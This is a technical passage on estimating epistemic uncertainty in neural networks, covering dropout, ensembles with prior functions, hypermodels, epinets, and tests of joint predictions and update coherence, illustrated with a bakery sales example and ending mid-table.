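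Suppose a network with one layer of ten units has to estimate a single number, the average of past observations is 50, and dropout turns each unit off half the time. With no penalty on the weights, the best equal weights are $50/5.5 = 9.09$. The network's predictions then have a mean of 45.5 and a standard deviation of 14.4, whether it has seen ten observations or ten thousand. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) points out that the variance of these predictions also ignores how much the observations vary and grows with the square of their average. Measuring demand in dozens of loaves instead of hundreds would not matter, but a product that sells twice as much would have twice the standard deviation, even if its sales varied no more.

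Defenders of dropout reply that the rate should not be fixed. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, have the network learn the rate by minimising

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[\ln P(y_i \mid x_i, w)\big] + \frac{1}{N}\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{prior}),$$

where $q$ is the dropout distribution over the weights $w$ and $N$ is the number of examples. The second term favours a rate near 0.5, but its weight shrinks as $N$ grows. Copies of old examples count towards $N$, so the result about copied data no longer applies. In a test on noisy points along a straight line, the learned rates were near 0.5 in every layer with 10 points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the uncertainty about the line fell.

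This answers the objection about repeated data, although Osband and colleagues note that nothing guarantees how quickly the uncertainty falls. A learned rate is also the same for all inputs, so it does not by itself make the network less certain where it has no data. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) trained networks on a curve with a gap in the middle of the data. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian network sampled by MCMC both became less certain in the gap, while dropout's uncertainty stayed nearly flat. They fixed the dropout rate at 0.15, so they did not test a learned rate. Combining dropout networks trained from different random starts increased the uncertainty in the gap, but this requires training an ensemble.

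*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) also objects that the shape of the distribution is an artefact of the method. For two weights, dropout always gives a mixture of four points, even when the true posterior is a single smooth peak.

### Ensembles and bootstrapping

An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately, usually from different random starting weights and with the data in a different order. The computation needed for both training and prediction grows in proportion to the number of members. The number of members also limits how many possibilities the ensemble can represent. Suppose a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability, and each member is an independent draw from the posterior over these two possibilities. With three members, there is a one-in-eight chance that all of them predict tails, in which case an agent that relied on them and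 was rewarded only for heads would have no reason to try the coin.

Random starting weights do not always produce different functions. In linear regression, the loss has a single minimum, so all the ensemble members end up identical however little data there is. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) uses this case as a sanity check, which plain ensembles fail. A neural network's loss has many minima, and in the paper's experiments plain ensembles of networks did improve on a single network. The members can still agree far from the data because nothing in training makes them differ there.

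Bootstrapping gives each ensemble member its own version of the data. One method draws examples with replacement until the new dataset is as large as the original, another includes each example with probability one half, and a third adds random noise to the outcomes. The members' predictions then differ where they depend on only a few examples.

In the 2018 paper, Osband and colleagues show that bootstrapping leaves out some uncertainty. They trained small networks on eleven points, evenly spaced from −1 to 1, with an output of zero at every point except the last. The members of a plain ensemble barely disagreed anywhere. In a bootstrapped ensemble, some members never saw the last point, so they disagreed about inputs above 1. They still agreed on zero below −1, because every resample of the nearby points had outputs of zero. Likewise, if an agent has never received a reward, resampling its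 experience will not lead it to expect one somewhere new.

### Prior functions

A prior function supplies the disagreement that the data cannot. Each member $k$ gets a second network $p_k$ with random weights that never change, and its prediction is the sum

$$f_{\theta_k}(x) + p_k(x).$$

Training adjusts only $\theta_k$ to make the sum fit the data. Where there is data, the trainable part learns to cancel the fixed part and produce the right prediction. Elsewhere, it has no examples to learn this from, so the members' predictions still differ.

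For example, suppose a network predicts how far the day's bread sales will be from their average, given the temperature. The bakery has records for 10, 15 and 20 degrees, and the difference was zero each time. Suppose also that the trainable part stays flat above 20 degrees. Two members might look like this:

| | 10° | 15° | 20° | 30° (no data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member: prior function | 2 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
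| First member: trainable part | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| First member: prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Second member: prior function | −1 | 0 | 2 | −3 |
| Second member: trainable part | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Second member: prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

The disagreement at 30 degrees is an assumption, set by the size and shape of the random functions. If the prior functions and the trainable parts were all straight lines, data from two temperatures would be enough to cancel the priors everywhere. The members would then agree at every temperature, and their agreement would be overconfident unless sales really did follow a straight line. The designer also has to choose the scale of the prior functions, because the members agree too soon if it is too small and need more data to cancel the priors if it is too large.

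In one case the procedure is exact. Let the outcomes be $y_i = \theta_*^\top x_i$ plus normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and let the prior for each coefficient in $\theta_*$ be normal with mean 0 and variance $\lambda$. Draw coefficients $\tilde\theta$ from the prior, add fresh noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to every outcome to get $\tilde y_i$, and compute

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\tilde y_i - (\tilde\theta + \theta)^\top x_i\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\|\theta\|^2.$$

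Then $\tilde\theta + \hat\theta$ is a draw from the exact posterior. Here $\tilde\theta$ serves as the prior function, and the added noise is a form of bootstrapping.

The bagel example shows why both are necessary. The owner's belief about the change in the shop's profit has mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose each test in the shop has a noise variance of 1. After $n$ tests, the procedure gives

$$\tilde\theta + \hat\theta = \frac{\tilde\theta + \sum_i \tilde y_i}{n+1}.$$

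The prior draw contributes $1/(n+1)^2$ to the variance and the added noise contributes $n/(n+1)^2$, which sum to the exact posterior variance, $1/(n+1)$. Each contributes half of the variance after one test, but the noise contributes 90% after nine. Leaving out prior functions therefore makes an ensemble most overconfident where data are scarce, while leaving out bootstrapping does so where data are plentiful.

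Without bootstrapping, the owner could still get the right variance by drawing the prior with $n+1$ times its true variance. But no single factor is right if some products have had more tests than others. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear regression. An ensemble that has prior functions but no bootstrapping, and that is right on average, must have an expected KL divergence from the true posterior of at least

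$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \ln\frac{1 + T\bar\gamma}{1 + T\gamma_i},$$

where $T$ is the number of examples, $\gamma_i$ is the signal-to-noise ratio in direction $i$ and $\bar\gamma$ is the average of these ratios. The bound is zero if they are all equal. With two directions, ratios of 1.9 and 0.1, and 100 examples, it is 0.79 nats, and more data would not reduce it. This helps to explain why earlier researchers disagreed about bootstrapping. One sceptical paper had tested small ensembles on problems with little noise and looked only at marginal predictions.

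Nobody has an exact result of this kind for neural networks, and procedures that are equivalent in linear models can perform differently. In linear regression, penalising each member for moving away from its own random starting weights has the same effect as a prior function. In the 2018 deep reinforcement learning experiments, fixed prior functions worked far better than the penalty, possibly because a penalty on a very large number of weights has little control over the function they produce. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) still applies the penalty to the network that predicts which of a language model's answers people will prefer.

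### Hypermodels

A thirty-member ensemble costs thirty times as much as one network and still offers only thirty functions. A hypermodel generates a network's weights from the index $z$, so it can produce as many as anyone cares to draw. In the linear version, $z$ is a list of standard normal numbers and the weights are

$$\theta = a + Bz,$$

where training adjusts the vector $a$ and the matrix $B$. An ensemble is the special case in which $z$ simply picks out one column of $B$ and $a$ is zero.

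Bootstrapping has to work without storing a separate dataset for each function. *Hypermodels for Exploration* (Dwaracherla, Lu and colleagues, 2020) gives each example $i$ a fixed random vector $c_i$ and trains the function with index $z$ to predict $y_i + \sigma c_i^\top z$. Each value of $z$ therefore has its own noisy copy of the data, fixed throughout training. In bandit experiments, linear hypermodels matched results that would otherwise have required ensembles of hundreds or thousands of models. The paper also proves that a linear hypermodel of a neural network can represent essentially any distribution over functions, so generating the weights with a second neural network adds no expressive power.

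The drawback is that a network with a million weights and an index of 30 numbers needs 31 million parameters. This 31-fold increase is impractical for a large network unless the designer restricts $B$.

### The epinet

The epinet avoids generating the whole network. It is a small network that adds a correction, which depends on $z$, to the output of an ordinary one:

$$f(x,z) = \mu(x) + \sigma^L(\phi(x), z) + \sigma^P(\phi(x), z).$$

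Here $\mu(x)$ is the output of the ordinary network, called the base network, and $\phi(x)$ is a set of features from inside it, such as the values in its last hidden layer. The correction has a trainable part $\sigma^L$ and a fixed random part $\sigma^P$, a prior function. In the version that Osband and colleagues tested, the trainable part feeds the features and $z$ into a small network, which returns one list of numbers for each class. The trainable part then takes the dot product of each list with $z$.

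For each batch of examples, training draws a few values of $z$, computes the ordinary log loss of $f(x,z)$ for each, averages the results and adds a small penalty on the size of the weights. It then updates the parameters as usual, except that a "stop-gradient" treats the features passed to the epinet as constants, so training the epinet does not change the features that the base network has learnt. Osband and colleagues found that the stop-gradient made good performance on new inputs more reliable. A designer can also freeze a pretrained base network and train only the epinet.

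Training with a loss on single outcomes can produce good joint predictions because the loss makes the function for each $z$ fit the data, while the prior function makes those functions differ elsewhere. Under the formula at the start of this section, these differences make the predicted outcomes depend on one another. Osband and colleagues prove that a linear epinet, trained with squared loss and noise of the form $\sigma c_i^\top z$, approaches the exact posterior as the index gets longer. The index has to be long because the noise in two examples should be independent, but its correlation is $c_i^\top c_j$. For random unit vectors, this is typically about 0.35 in magnitude with 8 dimensions, 0.18 with 30 and 0.03 with 1,000.

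### Against a hundred networks on ImageNet

Osband and colleagues tested the epinet on ImageNet with ResNets, a standard family of image networks. They trained 100 separate copies of the 50-layer version and combined them into ensembles of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. They then froze four ResNets with 50 to 200 layers and trained an epinet on each. Each epinet had an index of 30 numbers and one hidden layer of 50 units. Training an epinet took 9 passes through the data, compared with 90 for a ResNet. For the 50-layer network, the trainable part of the epinet has about 1.6 million parameters, while the network itself has about 25 million.

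To score joint predictions, they took two images at a time, drew ten images from each pair with replacement, and computed the log loss on all ten labels together. The ResNets with epinets had a much lower joint loss than the ensemble of 100, with fewer total parameters than two of its members. Each prediction was an average over 1,000 values of $z$. The base network runs only once for all of them, and the epinet accounted for less than half of the total computation. Accuracy and marginal log loss hardly changed.

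They also tuned several published methods for joint loss. SNGP, a last-layer method, did not match an ensemble of ten. Dropout improved on a single ResNet but did worse than an ensemble that used similar compute per prediction. The closest competitor was a method for modelling noisy labels, which performed about as well as the 100-member ensemble. Its formula is a special form of epinet.

Two features of the comparison favour the epinet. The ensemble members had no prior functions, so part of the difference may come from the priors rather than the architecture. On the small synthetic problems, where the competitors did include ensembles with prior functions, the epinet still compared well for the amount of computation it used. The test also repeats images exactly, so a model scores well mainly by predicting that the same image will have the same label again. Cropping and flipping each copy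 raised every model's loss but did not change the ranking. Neither version measures how well the epinet captures dependence between different images, such as two breeds of dog that a network may confuse for the same reason.

*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), from the same research group, reports that epinets also outperformed large ensembles in a bandit problem, with far less computation. Other researchers have since adopted the design. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an epinet in place of an ensemble of value networks, and *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) attaches one to a pretrained language model to choose which texts people should label.

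### Large pretrained networks

Few organisations can afford to train a large language model several times, so most methods at this scale start from one trained model and vary it. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) provides the best evidence on what this approach gives up. It measures disagreement as the average log loss of an ensemble's members minus the log loss of the ensemble. The rest of the avoidable loss comes from errors that the members share, and comparing the members cannot reveal it.

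Disagreement between models shrinks as they grow, but their shared error shrinks faster. According to trends fitted to six groups of models, models with ten times as many parameters keep 63% to 83% of the disagreement and 47% to 68% of the shared error. Ensembles of larger models would then reveal a larger share of what the models have not learned. How fast this share grows depends on an uncertain estimate of the loss that even a perfect model would have. Most of the ensembles still made worse predictions than one larger model with the same total compute.

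Sharing part of the training removes much of the disagreement. In small character-level models, the fraction lost was about

$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445},$$

where $b/T$ is the share of training that the members have in common. Members that separate halfway through training lose 63% of the disagreement between independently trained models, and those that separate for the last tenth lose about 82%. LoRA ensembles, which freeze a trained model and give each member its own small set of added weights, did worse still. When the members shared five-eighths of the training, LoRA pairs had between a half and a quarter of the disagreement of pairs that retrained all their weights.

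Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that Laplace approximations and Bayesian versions of LoRA are likely to have the same weakness, because they too explore the area around a single solution. They cite Mühlematter and colleagues, who found good diversity and calibration in LoRA ensembles for classification. But that study compared LoRA ensembles with ensembles fine-tuned from one pretrained model, not with models trained separately from the start.

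The experiments did not include epinets, which also depend on a single trained network. The designer can set how much disagreement a prior function creates, so an epinet need not lose diversity in the same way. But more disagreement helps only where the base network is likely to be wrong. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded ensemble members for disagreeing, the members' individual predictions got worse, which cancelled most of the benefit. An epinet that receives only the base network's features also cannot distinguish between two inputs with identical features. The ImageNet version partly avoids this because some of its prior functions take the image itself as input.

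*Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) estimates a large model's uncertainty using smaller draft models trained to imitate it. The estimate combines the disagreement among the drafts with the gap between their average prediction and the large model's. This avoids running the large model repeatedly, but it gives an uncertainty score for each prediction without specifying how the predictions depend on one another.

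For a network small enough to train many times, an ensemble with both bootstrapping and prior functions is the safest starting point because it is simple and, in the linear case, exact. For a large pretrained network, an epinet has the best results on joint predictions so far, though these results are mostly on image classification and from the group that invented it.

| Method | What each draw changes | Main cost | Typical failure |
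|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by backprop | Every weight, independently | About twice the parameters | Variance too small |
| Dropout | Which hidden units are active | One pass per draw | With a fixed rate, uncertainty does not shrink as data repeat |
| Stochastic-gradient MCMC | All weights, using snapshots of a noisy training run | Very long training | Short runs miss much of the posterior |
| Laplace approximation | Weights near one trained solution | Estimating the curvature | Misses other solutions |
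| Last-layer methods | The last layer only | Small | Misses uncertainty about the features |
| Plain ensemble | The whole network | One full network per member | Members can agree where there is no data |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | The network and its training data | One full network per member | Cannot imagine outcomes unlike those in the data |
| Ensemble with bootstrapping and prior functions | The network, its data and a fixed random function | One full network per member, plus the fixed functions | Sensitive to the scale of the prior functions |
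| Linear hypermodel | All weights, generated from the index | Network size times index length | Too big for large networks |
| Epinet | A small correction to the output | Less than one extra network in the ImageNet test | Depends on the base network's features and the prior scale |

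## Testing joint predictions and updates

A useful test has to score a network's predictions for several outcomes jointly, because scores on single held-out outcomes cannot show whether predictions for different inputs vary together in the right way. It should also check the network's predictions after it has learned from new data, because an agent will act on those predictions next.

### The Neural Testbed

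Osband and colleagues built the Neural Testbed from synthetic problems in which the tester knows the true probabilities. Each problem has five steps:

1. Draw a network with random weights and treat it as the truth. It takes two numbers as input, has two hidden layers of 50 units, and gives the probabilities of two classes.
2. Draw between 1 and 1,000 training inputs at random, and draw a label for each from the true network's probabilities.
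3. Train the method under test on these examples.
4. Draw new inputs and labels, one at a time for the single score and ten at a time for the joint score.
5. Take the log of the probability that the true network gives these labels, subtract the log of the probability that the trained method gives them, and average over 1,000 draws.

The testbed repeats this for ten true networks at each of seven training-set sizes and three noise levels. A method's score is its log loss minus that of a forecaster who knows the true network. Even an exact Bayesian would score above zero, since a limited training set does not reveal the true network. Osband and colleagues tuned every method to minimise its score on single predictions plus a tenth of its score on joint predictions.

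| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Single score | Ten-outcome score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 79.3% | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Plain ensemble | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 79.3% | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by backprop | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 79.3% | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
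| Stochastic-gradient MCMC | 79.6% | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods differ more in their joint scores than in their single scores, which are nearly tied. On geometric average, MCMC gave the ten observed labels about 1.5 times the probability that the plain network did. Calibration error does not reveal this gap. Choosing the method with the lowest calibration error would mean picking the plain network. The ensemble with prior functions has the highest calibration error but the second-best joint score.

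A plain network treats the ten outcomes as independent, so its joint score should be ten times its single score, or 1.29. The reported figure is slightly higher, probably because of sampling error. MCMC's joint score is well below ten times its single score. If MCMC updated exactly after each outcome, its ten single scores would average 0.095, compared with 0.122 without updating.

Prior functions helped most when there was little training data, and in two dimensions 100 examples is already a lot. Osband and colleagues plotted individual ensemble members and found that the boundaries between classes were similar across the plain ensemble but varied across the ensemble with prior functions. Enlarging the plain ensemble beyond ten members brought no clear improvement.

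The ensemble with prior functions had an unusual advantage, however, because Osband and colleagues drew its prior functions from the same distribution as the true networks. A designer rarely has such good prior knowledge, so the table shows how much prior functions can help when they suit the problem. To check robustness, Osband and colleagues kept the tuned settings but changed the true networks, using seven activation functions and hidden layers of 5 to 100 units. The methods' joint scores stayed highly correlated across these changes, but their single scores were sometimes negatively correlated between dissimilar kinds of network.

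### From scores to regret

The same work tested whether the scores predict good decisions. Each bandit problem had 1,000 actions, each described by 50 random numbers. A random neural network determined each action's chance of a reward. The agent used Thompson sampling for 50,000 steps, drawing one prediction function at random at each step and acting on it.

Total regret correlated strongly with the ten-outcome score from the two-dimensional testbed but not significantly with the single-outcome score. The same pattern appeared in smaller bandits with 2 and 10 dimensions.

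This is direct evidence that joint scores matter for exploration, but it comes from only six methods. Four have no prior functions and joint scores between 1.35 and 1.38, and the other two have prior functions and joint scores of 1.02 and 1.11. Most of the variation in joint scores is therefore between two groups, and any other advantage of the second group could produce the same correlation. The six single scores lie between 0.128 and 0.130, which leaves hardly any variation for regret to correlate with, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen if one method made much worse single predictions than another.

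The bandits used the same family of random networks as the testbed. The bandit tests did not include MCMC, which had the best joint score, because retraining it throughout a run would have taken too much computation.

### The case against joint log loss

Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020), in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, had already tried joint log loss and rejected it, though they accept that dependence between predictions matters. In their regression experiments, the joint scores depended almost entirely on the quality of the single predictions, so they added little information. Test inputs drawn at random are also usually far apart, so their outcomes are almost unrelated and predicting dependence correctly improves the score little.

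Their alternative, the cross-normalised log-likelihood, removes differences in the single predictions. It keeps the correlations $C$ that a model predicts, but replaces the model's means and standard deviations with those of a reference model:

$$\text{XLL} = \ln \mathcal{N}\big(y \,\big|\, \mu_{\text{ref}},\; \text{diag}(\sigma_{\text{ref}})\, C\, \text{diag}(\sigma_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

where $y$ is the list of observed outcomes and $\mathcal{N}$ is the normal density. For example, suppose bagels do one standard deviation better than the reference forecast in both the bakery's shop and its market stall. A model that predicts a correlation of 0.8 then scores 0.96 nats higher than one that predicts no correlation. If bagels do one standard deviation better in the shop and one worse at the stall, the first model scores 3.49 nats lower.

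Wang and colleagues avoid unrelated inputs by testing each model on groups of five inputs that are highly correlated under the reference model. Each model serves as the reference in turn, so the result does not depend on a single choice of reference.

On synthetic data, they could compare each model's correlations with the true ones, and the new score agreed well with this comparison. It also agreed with results on a practical task, in which a model chooses training examples to improve predictions at known test inputs. A common approach to this task ignores correlations and chooses the examples with the largest predictive variance. Its results had no apparent relation to the accuracy of the variances.

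They then ranked seven models on eight real datasets, from 0 for the best to 6 for the worst. A careful form of MCMC had the best average rank, 1.82, followed by a plain ensemble at 1.91 and a Gaussian process at 2.02. Bayes by backprop averaged 4.36. Dropout came last at 4.73, although its single predictions were good.

The two studies' results agree on MCMC, dropout and Bayes by backprop but differ on plain ensembles, which did no better than a single network on the testbed's joint score. One study used regression and the other classification. Replacing the variances may also reduce the penalty for an ensemble whose members differ in the right pattern but by too little.

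### Repeating two inputs

The testbed results show that joint log loss can add information when inputs have two dimensions. In more dimensions, later work by Osband and colleagues supports the complaint about random inputs. On logistic regression problems with five or more dimensions, they compared an ideal model with one that always predicts 50%. The two models' scores differed by less than a factor of two, even with 10,000 random inputs scored together. On a 100-dimensional version of the testbed, scoring ten outcomes together on random inputs gave no more information than scoring single outcomes.

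Their solution, dyadic sampling, changes the test inputs but keeps the log loss. The tester picks two inputs at random and draws ten test inputs from those two, with replacement. Each input appears about five times, so a model that learns from one outcome can better predict the next outcome at the same input.

The earlier example of a bag of coins, each with its own unknown chance of heads, shows why the test needs two inputs. The table gives the expected log loss on four flips for three models. The first, which is correct, learns about each coin separately. The second treats all flips as independent, and the third assumes every coin has the same unknown chance of heads.

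| Coins tested | Learns about each coin | Independent flips | Same chance for every coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four coins, one flip each | 2.77 | 2.77 | 2.97 |
| One coin, four flips | 2.52 | 2.77 | 2.52 |
| Two coins, two flips each | 2.66 | 2.77 | 2.82 |

The correct model does no better than the one that assumes independence when the test uses four different coins. Nor does testing one coin repeatedly distinguish it from the model that cannot tell the coins apart, even though that model would be useless for choosing between them. The correct model outperforms both of the others when the test uses two coins.

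With dyadic sampling, ten outcomes were enough to identify the best model in logistic regression at every dimension tested. On the 100-dimensional testbed, the large gaps between methods reappeared. Prior functions also kept their advantage up to larger training sets as the number of dimensions grew.

Osband and colleagues next trained the same methods on ten standard datasets, from measurements of iris flowers to small colour photographs. After tuning, no method made significantly better single predictions than a plain network. The methods' joint scores differed greatly and correlated with their testbed scores at 0.94 (interval 0.86 to 0.99). The pattern was essentially the same on the full training sets alone.

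The real-data test has the same weakness as the ImageNet comparison. Each image has one recorded label, so when an image is repeated, its labels always match. Suppose people are evenly split between two labels for an image that appears five times. A network that correctly treats the split as chance has a log loss of 3.47, while one that wrongly treats it as missing knowledge has a loss of 0.69. Collecting labels from several people for each image would remove this bias.

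Osband and colleagues call dyadic sampling a heuristic and note that a model could do well on it but badly on a larger joint test. They show that, under some conditions, pairs of inputs are enough for Gaussian processes. But two random inputs in 100 dimensions are usually almost unrelated, so the test penalises false dependence between different inputs but seldom rewards real dependence, such as between the bakery's shop and its stall. Choosing strongly related inputs, as Wang and colleagues do, tests real dependence better.

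### Testing the update itself

A joint prediction implies how forecasts should change after each outcome. In practice, an agent may update by retraining its network or taking a few more training steps, and the resulting forecasts need not match those the joint prediction implies. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) tests the update directly.

A model is coherent if its present forecast equals the average of the forecasts it expects to make after updating:

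$$P(Y) = \mathbb{E}_{Z}\big[P_Z(Y)\big],$$

where $Y$ is the outcome of interest, $Z$ is new data drawn from the model's own predictions, and $P_Z$ is the forecast after updating on $Z$. With exact Bayesian updating, the 50% forecast for the rye loaf becomes 82% after a sell-out and 18% otherwise, which averages 50%. Suppose a retrained network gives 90% after a sell-out and 30% otherwise. The average is 60%, so the network is incoherent: its forecast can be expected to rise by 10 percentage points before the owner has learned anything.

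If an agent with incoherent forecasts buys and sells bets at the prices those forecasts imply, someone else can combine trades that each look fair to the agent when it makes them but together guarantee it a loss. Reason and colleagues show that, if the agent's wealth must always cover what it might owe, the largest guaranteed loss is a fraction $D/(1+D)$ of its initial wealth, where $D$ is the total variation distance between the two sides of the equation. For the rye forecast, $D$ is 0.1, so the largest guaranteed loss is about 9%.

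The size of the average change is hard to compare between models, because some models move more than others with each update. The incoherence ratio therefore divides the squared average change by the variance of the changes:

$$\Psi = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}[\delta]\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta - \mathbb{E}[\delta]\|^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the forecast after one simulated update. In the example, the average change is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the ratio is 0.11. A ratio of 1 means that drift and response to the data contribute equally to the movement.

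To estimate the ratio, the tester draws imaginary data from the model, updates the model, and records the new forecast, then repeats these steps, starting from the original model each time. This requires no test data or knowledge of the truth. The average change will differ from zero by chance, so the tester corrects the estimate for this. With 20 repetitions of the example, chance would add 0.0045 on average to a squared average change of 0.01.

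Reason and colleagues also test exact coherence with a series of bets. The tester starts with one unit of money and, in each round, bets that the forecast will drift in the same direction as before. If the model is coherent, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, so the tester can reject coherence as soon as the total reaches 20. Failure to reject is weak evidence of coherence, because an approximate Gaussian process had a measurable incoherence ratio on all 30 data splits, but the test rejected coherence on only 4 of them within 500 updates.

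A model can have a low incoherence ratio without being useful. The model that treats an unknown coin's flips as independent never changes its forecast, so it is perfectly coherent but learns nothing. Accurate models can also be incoherent. TabPFN, a network trained in advance to make predictions from a table of examples, had the lowest log loss on seven of eight tabular datasets. On the five classification datasets, its incoherence ratio was at least about ten times that of a full Laplace approximation, which was generally less accurate.

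Using a Bayesian method does not guarantee a low ratio either. BART, a Bayesian method that combines many decision trees, had a median ratio of 0.71, mostly because its sampler's results varied between runs. Ordinary logistic regression, which keeps only one setting of its weights, had a median below 0.01. The ratio is useful for ranking models on one problem but not for comparing problems, since a single method's ratio ranged from 0.008 to 0.12 across datasets.

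### Three formulas that should agree

Incoherence matters most when an agent chooses what to observe. Expected predictive information gain measures how much an observation $Z$ should reduce uncertainty about a target $Y$. Let $H$ be entropy, the expected log loss of a forecast that is correct, and let $Q$ be the average of the updated forecasts $P_Z$. Three standard formulas are

$$\begin{aligned}
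\text{Entropy form:}\quad & H[P] - \mathbb{E}_Z\big[H[P_Z]\big],\\
\text{Mutual-information form:}\quad & H[Q] - \mathbb{E}_Z\big[H[P_Z]\big],\\
\text{KL form:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_Z\big[\text{KL}(P_Z \,\|\, P)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

Exact Bayesian updating makes $Q$ equal to $P$, so the three formulas give the same number, and researchers use whichever is easiest to compute. For an incoherent model, $Q$ differs from $P$ and can vary with the observation.

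Suppose a network gives the rye an 80% chance of selling out next Saturday. The owner can run one of two trials, each with two equally likely results. Trial A would move the forecast to 90% or 70%, for an average of 80%. Trial B would move it to 88% or leave it at 80%, for an average of 84%.

| | Trial A | Trial B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy form | 0.032 | 0.067 |
| Mutual-information form | 0.032 | 0.006 |
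| KL form | 0.032 | 0.011 |

Trial B scores higher under the entropy form because the forecast becomes more confident on average, but most of that increase comes from drift rather than the trial's result. The mutual-information form compares the updated forecasts with their own average, so it doesn't count the drift. The KL form equals the mutual-information form plus $\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$. For small drifts, this extra term is proportional to the square of the drift, while the error in the entropy form is usually proportional to the drift.

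Reason and colleagues measured the effect in Bayesian linear regression with a mean-field approximation, which treats the weights as independent. They calculated the approximation exactly, so imperfect training could not affect the results. Each model started with 25 examples and chose 100 more from a pool of 1,000. The mean-field model acquired worse data than random choice when it used the entropy form, but came within 0.008 nats of the results from exact Bayesian choices when it used the mutual-information form.

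They then compared eight approximate models, including Laplace approximations, ensembles, dropout and Bayes by backprop, on 1,000 classification problems similar to those in the Neural Testbed. The entropy and mutual-information forms selected different data on 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model, and the entropy form's selections led to higher loss on average for every model. The KL and mutual-information forms differed on only 1% to 20% of decisions. With an exact Bayesian baseline, the forms always selected the same data.

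The incoherence ratio was a good predictor of how distorted the entropy form's values were, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across models on the same problem. It did not predict the loss from a disagreement between the two formulas, which depended on how accurate the model was before the update. Bayes by backprop and a type of transformer had about the same incoherence ratio, but the formulas disagreed on 80% of decisions for Bayes by backprop, losing 0.030 nats each time, and on 26% for the transformer, losing 0.0035 nats each time.

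For these models, replacing the entropy form is an easy precaution. The mutual-information form requires the entropy of an average of many forecasts. When that is hard to compute, as it can be for continuous outcomes, the KL form is a reasonable substitute. The experiments only tested choosing data by its value after one update, so it is unknown whether the errors grow when an agent plans several updates ahead.

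### What uncertainty benchmarks measure

Many researchers test epistemic uncertainty without scoring joint predictions or updates. They give each input one uncertainty score and check whether the score helps with a task. Paplhám and colleagues found that their rankings of methods changed from task to task. They explain that the tasks call for different scores, even with perfect knowledge.

A bakery that forecasts its daily sales sees Christmas Eve only once a year. Out-of-distribution detection aims to recognise unfamiliar inputs, so the best score depends only on how common the input is in each of two sets of data, not on whether the forecast is wrong. A second task is to find inputs where the forecast has a large avoidable error, meaning its expected loss beyond that of the best possible forecast. (Paplhám and colleagues call this regret, but it concerns one prediction and not a series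 of actions.) Christmas Eve may score highly here. In active learning, the best score is the expected improvement across all inputs from learning one more outcome. A record of Christmas Eve sales might improve the forecast for only one day a year, so it could score close to zero.

To measure avoidable error, Paplhám and colleagues used images that many people had labeled, including 10,000 photographs with about 50 labels each. They ranked fourteen methods by avoidable error on those photographs, and this ranking had a correlation of only 0.18 with the active-learning ranking. Its correlation with the ranking for out-of-distribution detection was 0.18 when the unfamiliar images were similar to the training images and 0.04 when they were very different. Rankings by avoidable error from two training runs had a correlation of 0.93, so random variation in training does not explain these low correlations.

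They also gave active learning the true avoidable error for each image, which no real system would have. On a collection of specialist image datasets, choosing the images with the largest avoidable error was about as good as random choice or worse. On a dataset of faces labelled with apparent ages, this method beat random choice, but standard uncertainty scores generally did better. The images with the largest avoidable error are therefore not necessarily the ones that would improve the model most.

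The rankings come from only one architecture per dataset and three to five training runs, which limits how far they generalise. But the mathematical differences between the tasks do not depend on which methods are tested, so a good result on out-of-distribution detection is weak evidence that a network will explore well.

### An order for the tests

The cheaper tests come first, so that a designer can discard poor candidates before running the expensive ones.

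1. Write down the decision, its payoff and the outcomes that affect it together. If the payoff is a sum of separate parts and the agent will not learn between choices, only step 2 and a trial of the decision itself are necessary.
2. Compare log loss and calibration on single outcomes, including inputs like those the agent is likely to choose. Keep a well-tuned plain network as a baseline.
3. Compare joint log loss on batches that repeat two inputs, using the same prediction function throughout each batch. Use separately observed outcomes for the repeats where possible, and try several amounts of training data.
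4. Test pairs of different inputs where one should be informative about the other, such as the same product in the shop and at the stall. Give all models the same means and variances if the aim is to compare only their correlations.
5. Simulate new data from each model, update it exactly as the agent would, and compare the average new forecast with the old one. If the agent chooses observations by information gain, check how often the entropy form and the mutual-information form disagree.
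6. Run the complete agent on simulated decisions with a known best action, and measure regret. Include some problems that do not match the prior functions, and compare the agent with one that chooses at random.

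## Choosing a rule for action

An agent also needs a rule that turns the network's predictions into an action. The same network can produce very different behavior under different rules, and some rules require much more from the network than others. In the table, $\mu(a)$ is the predicted average reward of action $a$, $\sigma(a)$ is the standard deviation of the agent's belief about that average, and $\tilde f$ is one prediction function drawn at random.

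| Rule | Action it selects | What the network must supply |
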